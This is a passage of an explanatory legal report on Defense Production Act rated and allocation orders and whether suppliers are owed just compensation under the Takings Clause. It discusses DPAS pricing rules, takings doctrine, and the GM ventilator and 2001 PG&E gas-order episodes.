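# Defense Production Act orders and the duty to pay compensation

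## The powers in the Act and the constitutional duty to pay

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. Administrations have since used it for missiles, pandemic supplies and baby formula, and the Pentagon has threatened to use it against Anthropic, an AI developer. An official acting under the DPA can require a company to fill the government's order before its other business, make it accept an order it would rather refuse, decide who receives scarce goods, and demand information.

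Suppose a circuit board maker has sold all its output through next spring when a Pentagon contracting officer sends it a rated order, which is a purchase order with a government priority rating. The company generally has to accept the order, build the government's boards first, and make a commercial customer wait. The government pays the price on the order, but the customer may cancel and never come back, and another buyer might have paid more for the same boards. The company wants to know who pays for those losses.

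The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means the property's fair market value. A company that claims it was underpaid for a DPA order must show that the order took property and that the price it received was less than the Constitution requires. Whether it can show this can depend on which DPA power the government used, so this section begins with the powers.

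### What the president can order, buy and ask for

The DPA began with seven titles, and three remain. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, sorts them by purpose in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026): Title I covers setting priorities among orders and allocating goods, Title III covers paying for more production, and Title VII contains the general provisions.

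Title I of the Act lets the government compel companies through rated orders and allocation orders. An allocation order directs how a company must reserve, distribute or use its materials, services or facilities. Willfully disobeying either kind of order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments, and subsidies to get companies to produce more of what the national defense needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. A company that takes a Title III loan or signs a purchase commitment has agreed to the terms, so it will rarely have a takings complaint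 about them, and almost all the hard cases arise outside Title III.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and expiry clause, a power to form voluntary agreements with industry, and the power to block certain foreign investments. It also contains section 705, under which the government can demand reports, records and testimony. These demands are compulsory too, but the government obtains information and doesn't buy anything.

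Presidents delegate most of these powers. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divided the Title I power among six departments by type of resource. Agriculture got food, Energy got energy, Health and Human Services got health resources, Transportation got civil transport, Defense got water, and Commerce got everything else. Commerce's share includes most manufactured goods, so companies usually deal with its rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, or DPAS (15 CFR part 700). President Trump amended the 2012 order in September 2026 so that the Interior and Energy departments can each use certain energy powers independently, according to the local news report *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

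Congress gave the power to rate purchase orders to the president, who delegated it to a department. Before anyone uses that power, the executive order generally requires a written determination that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. A contracting officer puts the rating on the circuit-board order only after these steps, none of which requires anyone to decide whether the rated order takes property.

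### The two functions of section 101(a)

The operative text is section 101(a) of the DPA, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). It has two numbered clauses.

Clause (1) lets the president require that contracts and orders (other than employment contracts) take priority over any others if the president deems them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." To secure that priority, the president may also require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept and perform those contracts and orders.

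Clause (2) is shorter and broader. It allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

The Act's numbering does not show the distinction that matters for compensation. In the first case, a company has already signed a contract with the Pentagon and also has contracts with private buyers. A priority rating on the Pentagon contract changes the order in which the company fills its contracts. The company chose the Pentagon as a customer and agreed to the price, but it loses control of its schedule and perhaps the goodwill of buyers whose orders are delayed.

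Forced acceptance is in the same clause but is different in kind. The company has no contract with the government and doesn't want one, and the order compels it to sell anyway. The company is paid but has no legal right to refuse. Allocation is similar because it too imposes a duty that the company never agreed to. It can also go further than a forced sale, since an official can use it to direct goods to a third party, or to make a company hold capacity in reserve, without any government purchase.

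DPA orders differ in their constitutional effect. A company that complains about rescheduling has a much weaker claim to have lost property than one whose inventory an official has sent to a stranger. Lawyers on both sides have reason to blur this difference, since the government would like every order to look like a scheduling rule with payment, and an unwilling supplier would like every order to look like a seizure.

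### What the scarcity findings limit

Section 101(b), at 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), is the main statutory limit on these powers, though it is easy to read too broadly. It requires the president to find both that a material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense requirements for it without disrupting its normal distribution in the civilian market enough to create appreciable hardship.

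Congress required these findings only where the president uses Title I powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." A single rated order for circuit boards doesn't do that, because it only gives one buyer priority with one supplier. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview presents the findings as a condition on any use of Title I, which is broader than the text.

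Executive practice fits the narrower reading. Under Executive Order 13603, a department head must make the findings and get the president's approval before using section 101(a) to control general distribution. Ordinary rated orders don't go through that procedure. In March 2020, President Trump made the findings in an executive order covering health and medical resources for the COVID-19 response, including protective equipment and ventilators. The same order controlled the general distribution of those goods by giving the health secretary power to allocate them across the whole country.

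There is a gray area. If an agency put ratings on so many orders for one kind of chip that civilian buyers could get none, a company could fairly argue that the ratings together controlled the market, whatever the agency called them. Section 101(b) has no threshold for this. It also refers to "material," whereas section 101(a) covers materials, services and facilities, which leaves room for dispute about whether someone who allocates a pure service needs the findings at all. (The 2012 order sidesteps the problem by reading "applicable services" into the procedure.)

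The findings matter less to a company seeking compensation than to one trying to stop an order. If a finding is missing, a company can argue that the order is unlawful and ask a court to block it. A takings claim usually assumes that the government acted within its authority and owes compensation for what it took, so making every required finding does not reduce the amount owed.

### How long the powers last, and what Congress may change

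Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. It also counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025. A four-month extension ended the second lapse, and the annual defense authorization act then extended the powers to September 30, 2026.

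The DPA very likely expires on December 11, 2026, under the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap funding law. The president signed it on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), dated August 2, moves the DPA's termination date from September 30 to December 11. GovConWire's summary of the signed law doesn't list the DPA, but the extensions it does list have the same dates as in the committee's text. By early December, Congress had enacted nothing to follow the stopgap law.

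Four provisions stay in force whatever happens on that date:

- 50 U.S.C. 4514, which bars the use of the DPA for wage or price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution
- 50 U.S.C. 4557, which protects companies from liability for what they do, or fail to do, in complying with a DPA order
- 50 U.S.C. 4558, on voluntary agreements with industry
- 50 U.S.C. 4565, on the review of foreign investments

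If Title I lapses, officials lose the power to issue new orders under it. A company whose property the government took under an earlier order would keep its claim to compensation, because the duty to pay comes from the Constitution rather than the Act.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 on April 15, 2026 to send it to the full House. In June, its lead sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding the same Title I changes to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

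The reported bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to deem an order necessary. That standard is higher on paper, but the bill would keep the word "deems", so the president would still decide whether an order is necessary.

The bill would also require that the powers be used to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster-relief law), or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on Title I generally. But the drafters put the requirement in section 101(b), beside the scarcity findings and under the same opening words about general distribution in the civilian market. As written, the bill would let the Pentagon keep issuing ordinary rated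 orders without a declared emergency, even if the committee meant to prevent that.

The bill's time limit also applies to control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. Such control could last one year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally reports to Congress that the extension is essential to meet defense requirements. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Agencies could waive or revise their own rules to speed the procurement of critical technologies and critical minerals under Title I.

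None of the Title I amendments mentions compensation. Another part of the bill could affect it indirectly, by requiring anyone who brings a civil action "challenging an action taken under this Act" to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Claims for money against the United States ordinarily go to a different court. A company that accepts the order as valid and only wants payment could argue that it isn't challenging the action, but the bill doesn't specify whether the requirement covers such a claim.

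### The four parts of a takings claim

The Takings Clause reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Courts apply it in four steps.

The claimant must own something the law recognizes as property. Land and goods qualify, and the Supreme Court has also accepted valid contracts and, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), trade secrets protected by state law. A circuit-board maker owns its boards, but it is much less clear that it owns the chance to sell next month's boards to whomever it likes. Much of what companies lose under DPA orders is this kind of opportunity.

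Most disputes are over whether property has been "taken", and the outcome often depends on which of two categories a court puts the case in. One is a physical taking, in which the government appropriates or occupies the property, for itself or for someone else. It then owes compensation however small the intrusion and however good the reason. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), cable-television equipment on the roof and side of a New York apartment building was enough to count as a physical taking. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) confirmed that the rule protects goods as well as land. A federal marketing order required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, and the Court treated this as a physical taking even though the growers kept an interest in any sale proceeds.

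In a regulatory taking the owner keeps the property and the government restricts its use. Governments do this constantly and usually owe nothing. A restriction becomes a taking only when it goes too far, and the leading test for that comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of the station. The city's landmarks commission refused. The Supreme Court found no taking, and it named three factors for such cases:

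- the economic impact of the restriction on the owner
- how far it interferes with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action

The Court gave no formula for weighing the factors. On the third factor, it said that a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a public program that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life" for the common good.

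Under these factors, the circuit-board maker has a weak claim if it has suffered only a delay. Courts measure the economic impact against the property as a whole, and a few weeks' disruption is a small part of a factory's value. The DPA also weakens the company's expectations, because it has been law since 1950 and anyone who invests in a plant that makes defense goods can be expected to know about it. The government would add that priority orders are a clear example of adjusting burdens. The company's best reply is that the *Penn Central* factors don't apply, because the government took the boards themselves under an order the company couldn't refuse, which makes this an appropriation.

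Under a narrower rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property is a taking, and courts do not weigh other factors. The rule is of limited help to a manufacturer because *Lucas* concerned beachfront lots, and the Court remarked that owners of goods should expect commercial regulation to make their goods worthless occasionally.

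The government nearly always meets the public use requirement. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public purpose, and national defense is a far easier case. An allocation order that sends goods to a private hospital or contractor can also meet the requirement if its purpose is public.

**Just compensation** is usually the property's fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts look at what the owner lost, not what the government gained. In most government appropriations, they do this after the government has taken the property and paid the owner nothing. With a rated order, the government first pays the supplier a price under the order itself, and the DPAS rules limit what the supplier may charge. If that price equals the market value of the boards, the company may be right that the government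 took its property but be owed no further compensation.

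## Rated orders and the price a supplier receives

The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders specify how soon a supplier must respond, which other jobs it must delay, and what rating it must put on its own purchases. They contain very little about price, and no figure or formula for what the government pays. If the supplier already sells the same thing to other customers, those prices largely determine what the government pays. Otherwise, the price is set by federal procurement rules and by negotiation in which the supplier may have no right to refuse the sale.

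### From the contracting officer to the last supplier

Suppose the circuit boards are for military radios. Commerce has authorized the Defense Department to put priority ratings on orders for approved programs, so the Pentagon's contracting officer can issue this one without asking Commerce first. Such orders are routine. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, put the Defense Department's use of Title I at more than 300,000 times a year. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, testifying for Congress's audit office, reported that five agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods and services. (The Pentagon's part of that total is a rough estimate based on how many prime contracts it awarded.)

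Every rated order must contain four things under section 700.12 of the rules, which CustomsMobile's *Title 15* reproduces as Commerce amended them in 2024:

- the priority rating and a symbol for the program
- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count)
- the signature of someone with authority to sign rated orders
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defense and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules

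Price is not on the list. Most orders state one anyway, but an order with the price still open can meet all four requirements.

The radio order would carry the rating DO-A7. "DO" sets the order's priority, and "A7" only identifies the program, defense electronics and communications equipment. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Commerce can also send a company a directive, an official instruction that can outrank even a DX order.

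A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must answer in writing and give reasons if it rejects the order. Orders for emergency preparedness can set a shorter deadline, as little as six hours if the hazard has already occurred and twelve if it is imminent. Six hours is too little time to negotiate a careful price for a complicated product.

Once the company accepts the order, it must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It has to delay commercial jobs only if it can't otherwise meet every rated order's date, but then it must do so even if this means diverting boards that are half built or ready to ship to another customer. If two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the dates are the same, the order received first takes priority. If the company can't buy parts in time, it must use parts from its own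 inventory, and it then has 90 days to place a DO order to replace them.

The company must also use rated orders to buy whatever it needs for the boards, a duty now in eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings*. Its order for chips carries the same DO-A7 rating, as does the chip maker's order for materials, and so on down the supply chain. The company can leave the rating off purchases under $125,000 or half of the government's "simplified acquisition threshold," whichever is larger, if it can get timely delivery without one. It may not use the rating to buy more than it needs or to get goods early, and it needs special permission to use the rating for production machinery. Russell found that companies and government program offices did not always understand the duty to pass ratings along.

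At the lower levels of the supply chain, the buyer is another private company. A chip maker that receives a rated order from a circuit board maker has the same duty to accept it as if the Pentagon had sent it. The chip maker may never deal with the government. If it thinks the price is too low, its dispute is with the board maker, which has no constitutional duty to compensate it.

Under eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*, either Commerce or the buyer can change or cancel a rating. The buyer can also add a rating to an ordinary order that the supplier has already accepted, and the supplier must then give that order priority from the day it receives the change. If an amendment to a rated order significantly alters the production schedule, it counts as a new rated order, and the supplier gets a new chance to accept or reject it.

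A company that refuses a rated order without a valid ground can be prosecuted under the DPA's criminal provision only if the refusal is willful. Military orders can bring heavier penalties because the DPAS rules also rest on the Selective Service Act and related statutes. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide from the chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology, gives the maximum penalty under those laws as a $50,000 fine and three years in prison. An injunction is probably a bigger threat to a busy factory. According to the guide, the government can seek one to make a supplier stop all other work until it finishes its rated orders.

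After most of the DPA expired in September 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* said that losing the Title I authority behind DPAS would probably affect contractors most widely. The second legal basis, the Selective Service Act, doesn't expire with the DPA. But its priority power covers orders for the armed forces and nuclear weapons programs, so it wouldn't support a rated order for hospital equipment.

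### When a supplier must or may say no

Section 700.13 starts from a duty to accept every rated order, and then makes exceptions. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier **must** reject an order in these cases:

- It can't deliver by the required date. (A conflict with unrated or lower-rated work is not a good enough reason.)
- The order is rated DO, and filling it on time would interfere with DO or DX orders that the supplier has already accepted.
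- The order is rated DX, and filling it on time would interfere with DX orders that the supplier has already accepted.
- Several orders of equal priority arrive on the same day and the supplier can't fill them all. It accepts the ones with the earliest delivery dates that it can fill and rejects the others.

In all of these cases, the supplier must also offer to accept the order for the earliest delivery date it can meet. A "mandatory rejection" is therefore closer to a counteroffer on the date, and it doesn't let an unwilling company avoid the sale.

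A supplier **may** reject an order in the following cases, again unless Commerce directs otherwise, and provided that it doesn't discriminate among customers:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.
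- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground doesn't apply when the buyer is the US government.
- Accepting or filling the order would violate another Commerce regulation or order under the DPA or the Selective Service Act and related statutes.

Other departments have parallel rules for their own resources. The Transportation Department's version, eCFR's *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, has nearly the same grounds for rejection as Commerce's rule. Unlike Commerce's rule, it also requires a supplier to reject an order if federal law prohibits the supplier from meeting the terms.

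A company can't refuse a rated order because another buyer offered more, because it objects to what the government will do with the product, or because it expects to lose money. The ground for refusal most open to argument is "an item not supplied", which an AI developer would probably cite if the government ordered a model without its usual restrictions.

The words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" apply to both lists. Commerce could therefore direct a supplier to take an order that the optional grounds would let it refuse, including one from a buyer that won't meet the supplier's payment terms. The statute requires only that the president find the company capable of performing, so a company can't be sure that the optional grounds will be available.

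### What the supplier may charge

Under section 700.13(a)(2), a supplier may not discriminate against rated orders, for example by charging higher prices or imposing different terms than for "comparable unrated orders." The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has the same wording, so the rule predates the 2024 amendments. Allocation orders have a matching price rule.

The supplier's own prices set the limit. If the board maker charges commercial customers $400 a board, it can charge the Pentagon $400 too. If a shortage pushes its commercial price to $550, it can charge the Pentagon $550 for a comparable new order. If it normally adds a fee for rush jobs, it should be able to add the same fee to a rated rush job. But it can't charge a premium for the rating itself, even though other customers might pay a great deal to have their orders filled first.

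Section 700.13(c)(1) lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. If the contracting officer offers $300 for the $400 board, the company can therefore reject the order. The provision doesn't use the word "price", but "terms of sale" would normally include it. The buyer can ask Commerce for help with a difficult supplier, but section 700.54 says help may be unavailable in some situations, including when the buyer is trying to secure a price advantage or overcome a supplier's regular terms.

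Unless Commerce steps in, the company can't charge more than $400 or be forced to accept less for a standard product with a steady price. That price is close to what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, so the company will have a hard time showing that the government underpaid it for the boards, regardless of what it lost on its other customers.

The two protections aren't equally strong. Commerce can direct a supplier to accept terms below its regular ones, but a supplier that wants to charge more than the rule allows has to ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception.

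The DPA's permanent ban on wage and price controls, 50 U.S.C. 4514(a), also bears on the price a supplier receives. It is written as a rule for reading the Act, no part of which "shall be interpreted as providing for" such controls without Congress's approval. The original 1950 Act included a power to set price and wage ceilings. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It added the express ban in October 1992, as the source note in Justia's *Limitation on actions without Congressional authorization* (2010) shows.

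Section 4514 clearly bars an official from using the DPA to set a maximum price for circuit boards across the market. How it applies to a single order is less clear. The rule against charging more for rated orders, which Commerce issued under the DPA, is a kind of price limit. The government's best answer is that the rule adopts whatever the supplier already charges and leaves the supplier free to raise its prices for everyone. That seems right to the extent that the supplier actually chose the price. The answer would be much weaker if Commerce directed the company to sell a $400 board for $300, since section 4514 has no exception for controls on a single seller.

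Courts have had few chances to decide this question. Baker notes a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside foreign-investment review, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. Even a supplier that won under section 4514 would have shown only that officials exceeded their powers, and the section would not entitle it to payment.

Title I has no pricing formula for rated orders, and the DPAS rules don't define "comparable." Suppose a board maker sells 90 percent of its output under three-year contracts at $400 and the rest on the spot market at $700. The contracting officer will cite the contract price, and the company will argue for the spot price. A single delivery next month looks more like a spot sale, but a very large order from a reliable payer looks more like a long-term contract. Quantity, timing, warranty and credit could all affect which sales count as comparable.

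Pricing is harder still for a product the company has never sold, because there are no unrated orders to cap the price and the company has no regular price to insist on. It might refuse the order on the ground that it doesn't supply the item. A baker could make that argument about an order for circuit boards, but it is weak for a company that designs boards to customers' specifications, because custom boards are what it supplies. Such a company may have a regular method of pricing, such as estimated cost plus a 20 percent margin. It could fairly call that method its established terms, though section 700.13 doesn't settle whether a pricing method qualifies.

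### How procurement rules fill in the number

A contracting officer who issues a rated order must also follow the ordinary rules for federal purchases, mainly the Federal Acquisition Regulation. These rules require a fair and reasonable price. How the officer determines that price depends mostly on whether the product has a commercial market.

For a commercial product, the officer looks at what others pay, using catalog prices, competing quotes and records of recent sales. The officer can ask the company for sales data but ordinarily can't demand certified cost data. This approach fits the DPAS price rule, which also starts from what the company charges other buyers.

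A custom military product usually has no market price, and often only one company can make it. For contracts above a dollar threshold, federal law then generally requires the company to give the government its cost or pricing data and certify that the data are current, accurate and complete. The two sides negotiate a price based on estimated costs plus profit. If defective data inflated the price, the government can later reduce it. On some contracts, the government instead reimburses the company's allowable costs and pays a fixed fee, which the law caps at 10 percent of the estimated cost for most work.

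A price based on costs can be far from market value. Suppose a board costs $250 to make and buyers in a shortage would pay $700. At cost plus a 10 percent fee, the company would receive $275. It would make a profit by the standards of procurement law but receive well under half of what the board would have sold for. This way of pricing a rated order seems more likely than any other to leave a gap between the contract price and just compensation. But a company that freely agreed to the price would struggle to complain about it later.

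When work must start before the price is settled, the government uses a letter contract, which the Pentagon calls an "undefinitized contract action." The company starts work under a limit on what the government will owe, recovers part of its costs as it goes, and negotiates the final price later. Defense Department rules generally set a target of 180 days for reaching agreement. If the talks fail, the standard contract clause lets the contracting officer set a reasonable price, even for goods the government has already received. The company can challenge that price through the ordinary process for contract disputes, without making a constitutional claim.

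These procurement rules don't fit perfectly with DPAS. A company that sells only at catalog prices and has never shown a customer its costs could argue that a demand for cost data departs from its regularly established terms, and reject the order under section 700.13(c)(1). That is a decent argument, though Commerce could direct the company to accept the order anyway. The procurement rules are also addressed to government buyers. When the board maker places a rated order with a chip supplier, some duties to provide cost data may pass down with the contract, but in most cases the two companies have to agree on a price even though the supplier can't refuse the sale.

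### The General Motors ventilators

In spring 2020 the federal government wanted ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and General Motors (GM) was preparing to build them with Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer near Seattle. TFLcar's *GM Secures $490 Million U.S. Government Contract To Produce Ventilators* describes an impasse over price in the contract talks. President Trump publicly attacked GM over the price and the number of machines it expected to make, as Autoblog (2020) reported. Then, on March 27, he directed the health secretary, Alex Azar, to use the Defense Production Act for GM's ventilators.

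The contract followed on April 8. It was the first for ventilators to carry a DPA rating, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). GM was to deliver 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and 30,000 in all by the end of August, for a total of $489.4 million, or about $16,313 each.

New Hampshire Public Radio's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (2020) noted that GM had already indicated it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government made it. The DPA's role in getting GM to build them is therefore easy to overstate. The rating did oblige GM to put the government's order ahead of its others. It also helped GM, because the government could use the Act to make parts suppliers sell to GM.

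GM might even have had grounds to refuse, since it made cars and had no ventilator business. The health department runs its own version of the priority system, which also lets a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Read literally, that exception would have covered GM. But the department could have overridden it, and the statutory test is whether a company is capable of doing the work, which GM evidently was.

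The rule about comparable orders couldn't produce a price because GM had no ventilator sales to compare. The best available benchmark was an earlier price for Ventec's machine. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier. GM's price was about 3 percent lower.

That comparison suggests the price was in the normal range, but it can't establish fair market value in April 2020. Hospitals and governments around the world were competing for ventilators that month, and a seller free to auction 30,000 of them could very likely have charged much more. On the other hand, an order for 30,000 would normally earn a discount larger than 3 percent, and a distributor's price includes a markup.

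GM said it planned to produce the ventilators at cost. *Federal Contract Clears Way for Ventilator Output* (Szczesny, 2020) reported that GM spokesman Jim Cain then told Fox News the company would lose money on the contract. A loss doesn't prove underpayment, because just compensation depends on what the property would have sold for, not what it cost to make. A carmaker setting up a new production line in a few weeks could easily spend more per ventilator than buyers would pay.

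The episode is a poor test of whether a supplier can be underpaid, because GM wanted to do the work and signed the contract. Still, it shows how the price of a rated order for a new product is set. While the parties were bargaining over the price, the president publicly threatened GM and then invoked a power to compel the sale. Outsiders cannot easily judge how freely GM agreed to the final price.

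### The California gas orders

The government is a very reliable payer, so in most disputes over rated orders the only question about money is how much the supplier should receive. In January 2001, however, the Energy Department ordered companies to keep selling natural gas to a customer that might not pay them.

The customer was Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which supplied gas and electricity across northern and central California. State law had frozen its electricity rates while wholesale power prices soared, leaving it with $6.6 billion in unrecovered power costs. Its gas business was sound, since it could pass the full cost of gas on to customers. But both businesses shared one credit rating, and gas suppliers feared the company would go bankrupt. On January 9, a company that supplied about 14 percent of the gas for PG&E's residential and small-business customers stopped selling to it.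 Others followed, until PG&E had lost about a quarter of its regular January supply. Many of the remaining suppliers wanted payment in advance or a third-party guarantee, and PG&E couldn't provide either. Its chief executive called the problem "a credit-based shortage, not a physical supply shortage."

On January 19, 2001, the last full day of the Clinton administration, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered 27 suppliers to keep selling gas to PG&E. Six of them had stopped or were threatening to, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *In final act, Richardson orders gas for PG&E* (2001). His successor, Spencer Abraham, extended the order four days later, and the intervention lasted about two weeks.

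The order applied to companies that had contracted with PG&E in the previous 30 days. They had to supply gas on terms consistent with those contracts, except that the order excluded accelerated payment, prepayment and other "extraordinary payment terms." PG&E would pay on its usual schedule, on the 25th of each month for the gas it had received the month before. A supplier that delivered on the first of a month therefore waited nearly eight weeks for its money.

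Two statutes supported the order. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 let the government authorize emergency purchases and set fair and equitable prices. The department's lawyers doubted that this Act also let the government force anyone to sell, so they used the DPA to require the sales.

Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, held a hearing on the orders in February. According to the committee's hearing record, *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2002), Gramm asked how the department could dictate the terms of sale without imposing the price controls that the DPA prohibits. Eric Fygi, the department's acting general counsel, replied in writing that the order set no prices. It used the regular commercial prices that the suppliers had recently charged PG&E, and no supplier had disputed the price. A unit of Goldman Sachs had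 raised the only question about the economic terms. Fygi added that if the department had needed to set a price, it would have used the 1978 gas law.

Gramm asked whether the department could use prices from two years ago if using prices from the last 30 days wasn't a price control. Fygi answered that he didn't understand the DPA to permit such a rollback. That limit is sensible, because recent prices are evidence of what the gas is worth and two-year-old prices would only reduce what the supplier receives. But prices in a volatile market can change a lot even in 30 days, so a supplier whose last contract predated a jump in prices would have had a fair complaint.

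The bigger problem with the department's answer is credit risk. The suppliers had agreed to their recent prices together with terms for when and how PG&E would pay. By mid-January, sellers who were free to choose their terms were asking for cash in advance. The order kept the old price but denied suppliers that protection. Suppose a company delivered $10 million of gas, with a 10 percent chance that PG&E would go bankrupt before paying and an expected recovery of half the debt if it did. The expected loss would be $10 million × 0.10 × 0.5, or $500,000, so PG&E's promise to pay $10 million would be worth about $9.5 million, even before interest. Gramm went too far when he told the hearing that sellers would never have accepted the price, but he had a good point about the terms.

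The Commerce Department's DPAS rules don't cover energy, and President Clinton's memorandum had replaced the government's normal internal procedures for the length of the emergency. Had the DPAS rules applied, suppliers might have rejected the orders, because one listed ground for rejection is that the buyer can't meet regularly established terms of payment. As Fygi understood it, some existing contracts let suppliers demand earlier payment if PG&E's credit failed, and those suppliers could have argued that this was an established term. Companies that began asking for prepayment only in January would have had a weaker case.

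Gramm then asked whether the federal government, having ordered the sales, would be liable if PG&E defaulted. Fygi said that would depend on the facts, and that a default might or might not amount to "a compensable regulatory taking," but he agreed that it would be "a legitimate issue." Treating the default as a possible regulatory taking favored the government, because most such claims fail. A supplier would have replied that the order had appropriated its gas and given it to someone else.

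Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming worried that a small gas producer that had to fight for years over payment could go out of business before it won, because small producers use the revenue from one well to start the next. The department's order applied mostly to resellers, which makes this concern less serious, though a reseller that isn't paid may not be able to pay its producers.

Nobody had to litigate any of this, because PG&E paid. Fygi told a House subcommittee in June 2001 that every supplier named in the orders had received full payment on schedule (*Statement of Eric J. Fygi*, 2001). Payment for gas delivered in early February fell due on March 25, only 12 days before PG&E filed for bankruptcy on April 6. A supplier still unpaid on the day of the filing would have been one of many creditors and would have needed an answer to Gramm's question.

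## Statutes that promise compensation, and the Act's silence

Title I contains no compensation clause that a gas supplier could have invoked if PG&E had gone bankrupt before paying. Section 101 lets the president require sales and allocate goods, but it does not cover a supplier that receives too little. Several other laws that compel a sale or a service do state a duty to pay, and one of them was once part of the DPA.

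### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

In the original *Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), Title II immediately followed the priority and allocation powers. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and parts, and the materials or facilities needed to make or run them. The president first had to determine that the property was needed for the national defense, that the need was too urgent to allow delay or the use of another source, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property "upon fair and reasonable terms."

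Title II required "just compensation" and set out how to pay it. The president had to determine the amount promptly, following the Fifth Amendment and valuing the property as of the time of the requisition. An owner who thought the amount too low received 75 percent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more.

Suppose the president valued a requisitioned stock of circuit boards at $1 million and the maker thought it was worth $1.4 million. The maker could reject the figure, collect $750,000, and sue. If the court agreed with the maker, the government would owe another $650,000. If the court put the value at $900,000, the government would owe only $150,000 more, and the maker would end up with $100,000 less than the original offer.

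The 75 percent was generous by earlier standards. A 1941 requisition law provided for payment of 50 percent during a dispute, as does a 1917 law on wartime ships and war material, which is still in the U.S. Code as *Procurement of ships and material during war*.

President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike. He didn't use Title II of the DPA, whose seizure procedure government lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful. The majority named two statutes that let the president take property under certain conditions, the Selective Service Act and Title II of the DPA, but didn't list Title I.

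Title II expired on June 30, 1953, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009, according to Neenan and Nicastro's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). An official can no longer requisition a company's circuit boards under the DPA, but can still use Title I to send a rated order that the company has to accept. The government may get the same boards either way, but under a rated order the company receives the price on the order, without Title II's official valuation or prompt part payment.

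### Compulsory orders with a payment clause

A requisition takes property outright, so a promise of compensation is unsurprising. Congress has also promised compensation in laws that work much more like Title I, under which the government places an order and the company must fill it.

Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916 let the president place compulsory orders for war material, which took precedence over a company's other business. It required "fair and just" compensation, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *American Smelting & Refining Co. v. United States* (1922), one of several First World War cases under the law.

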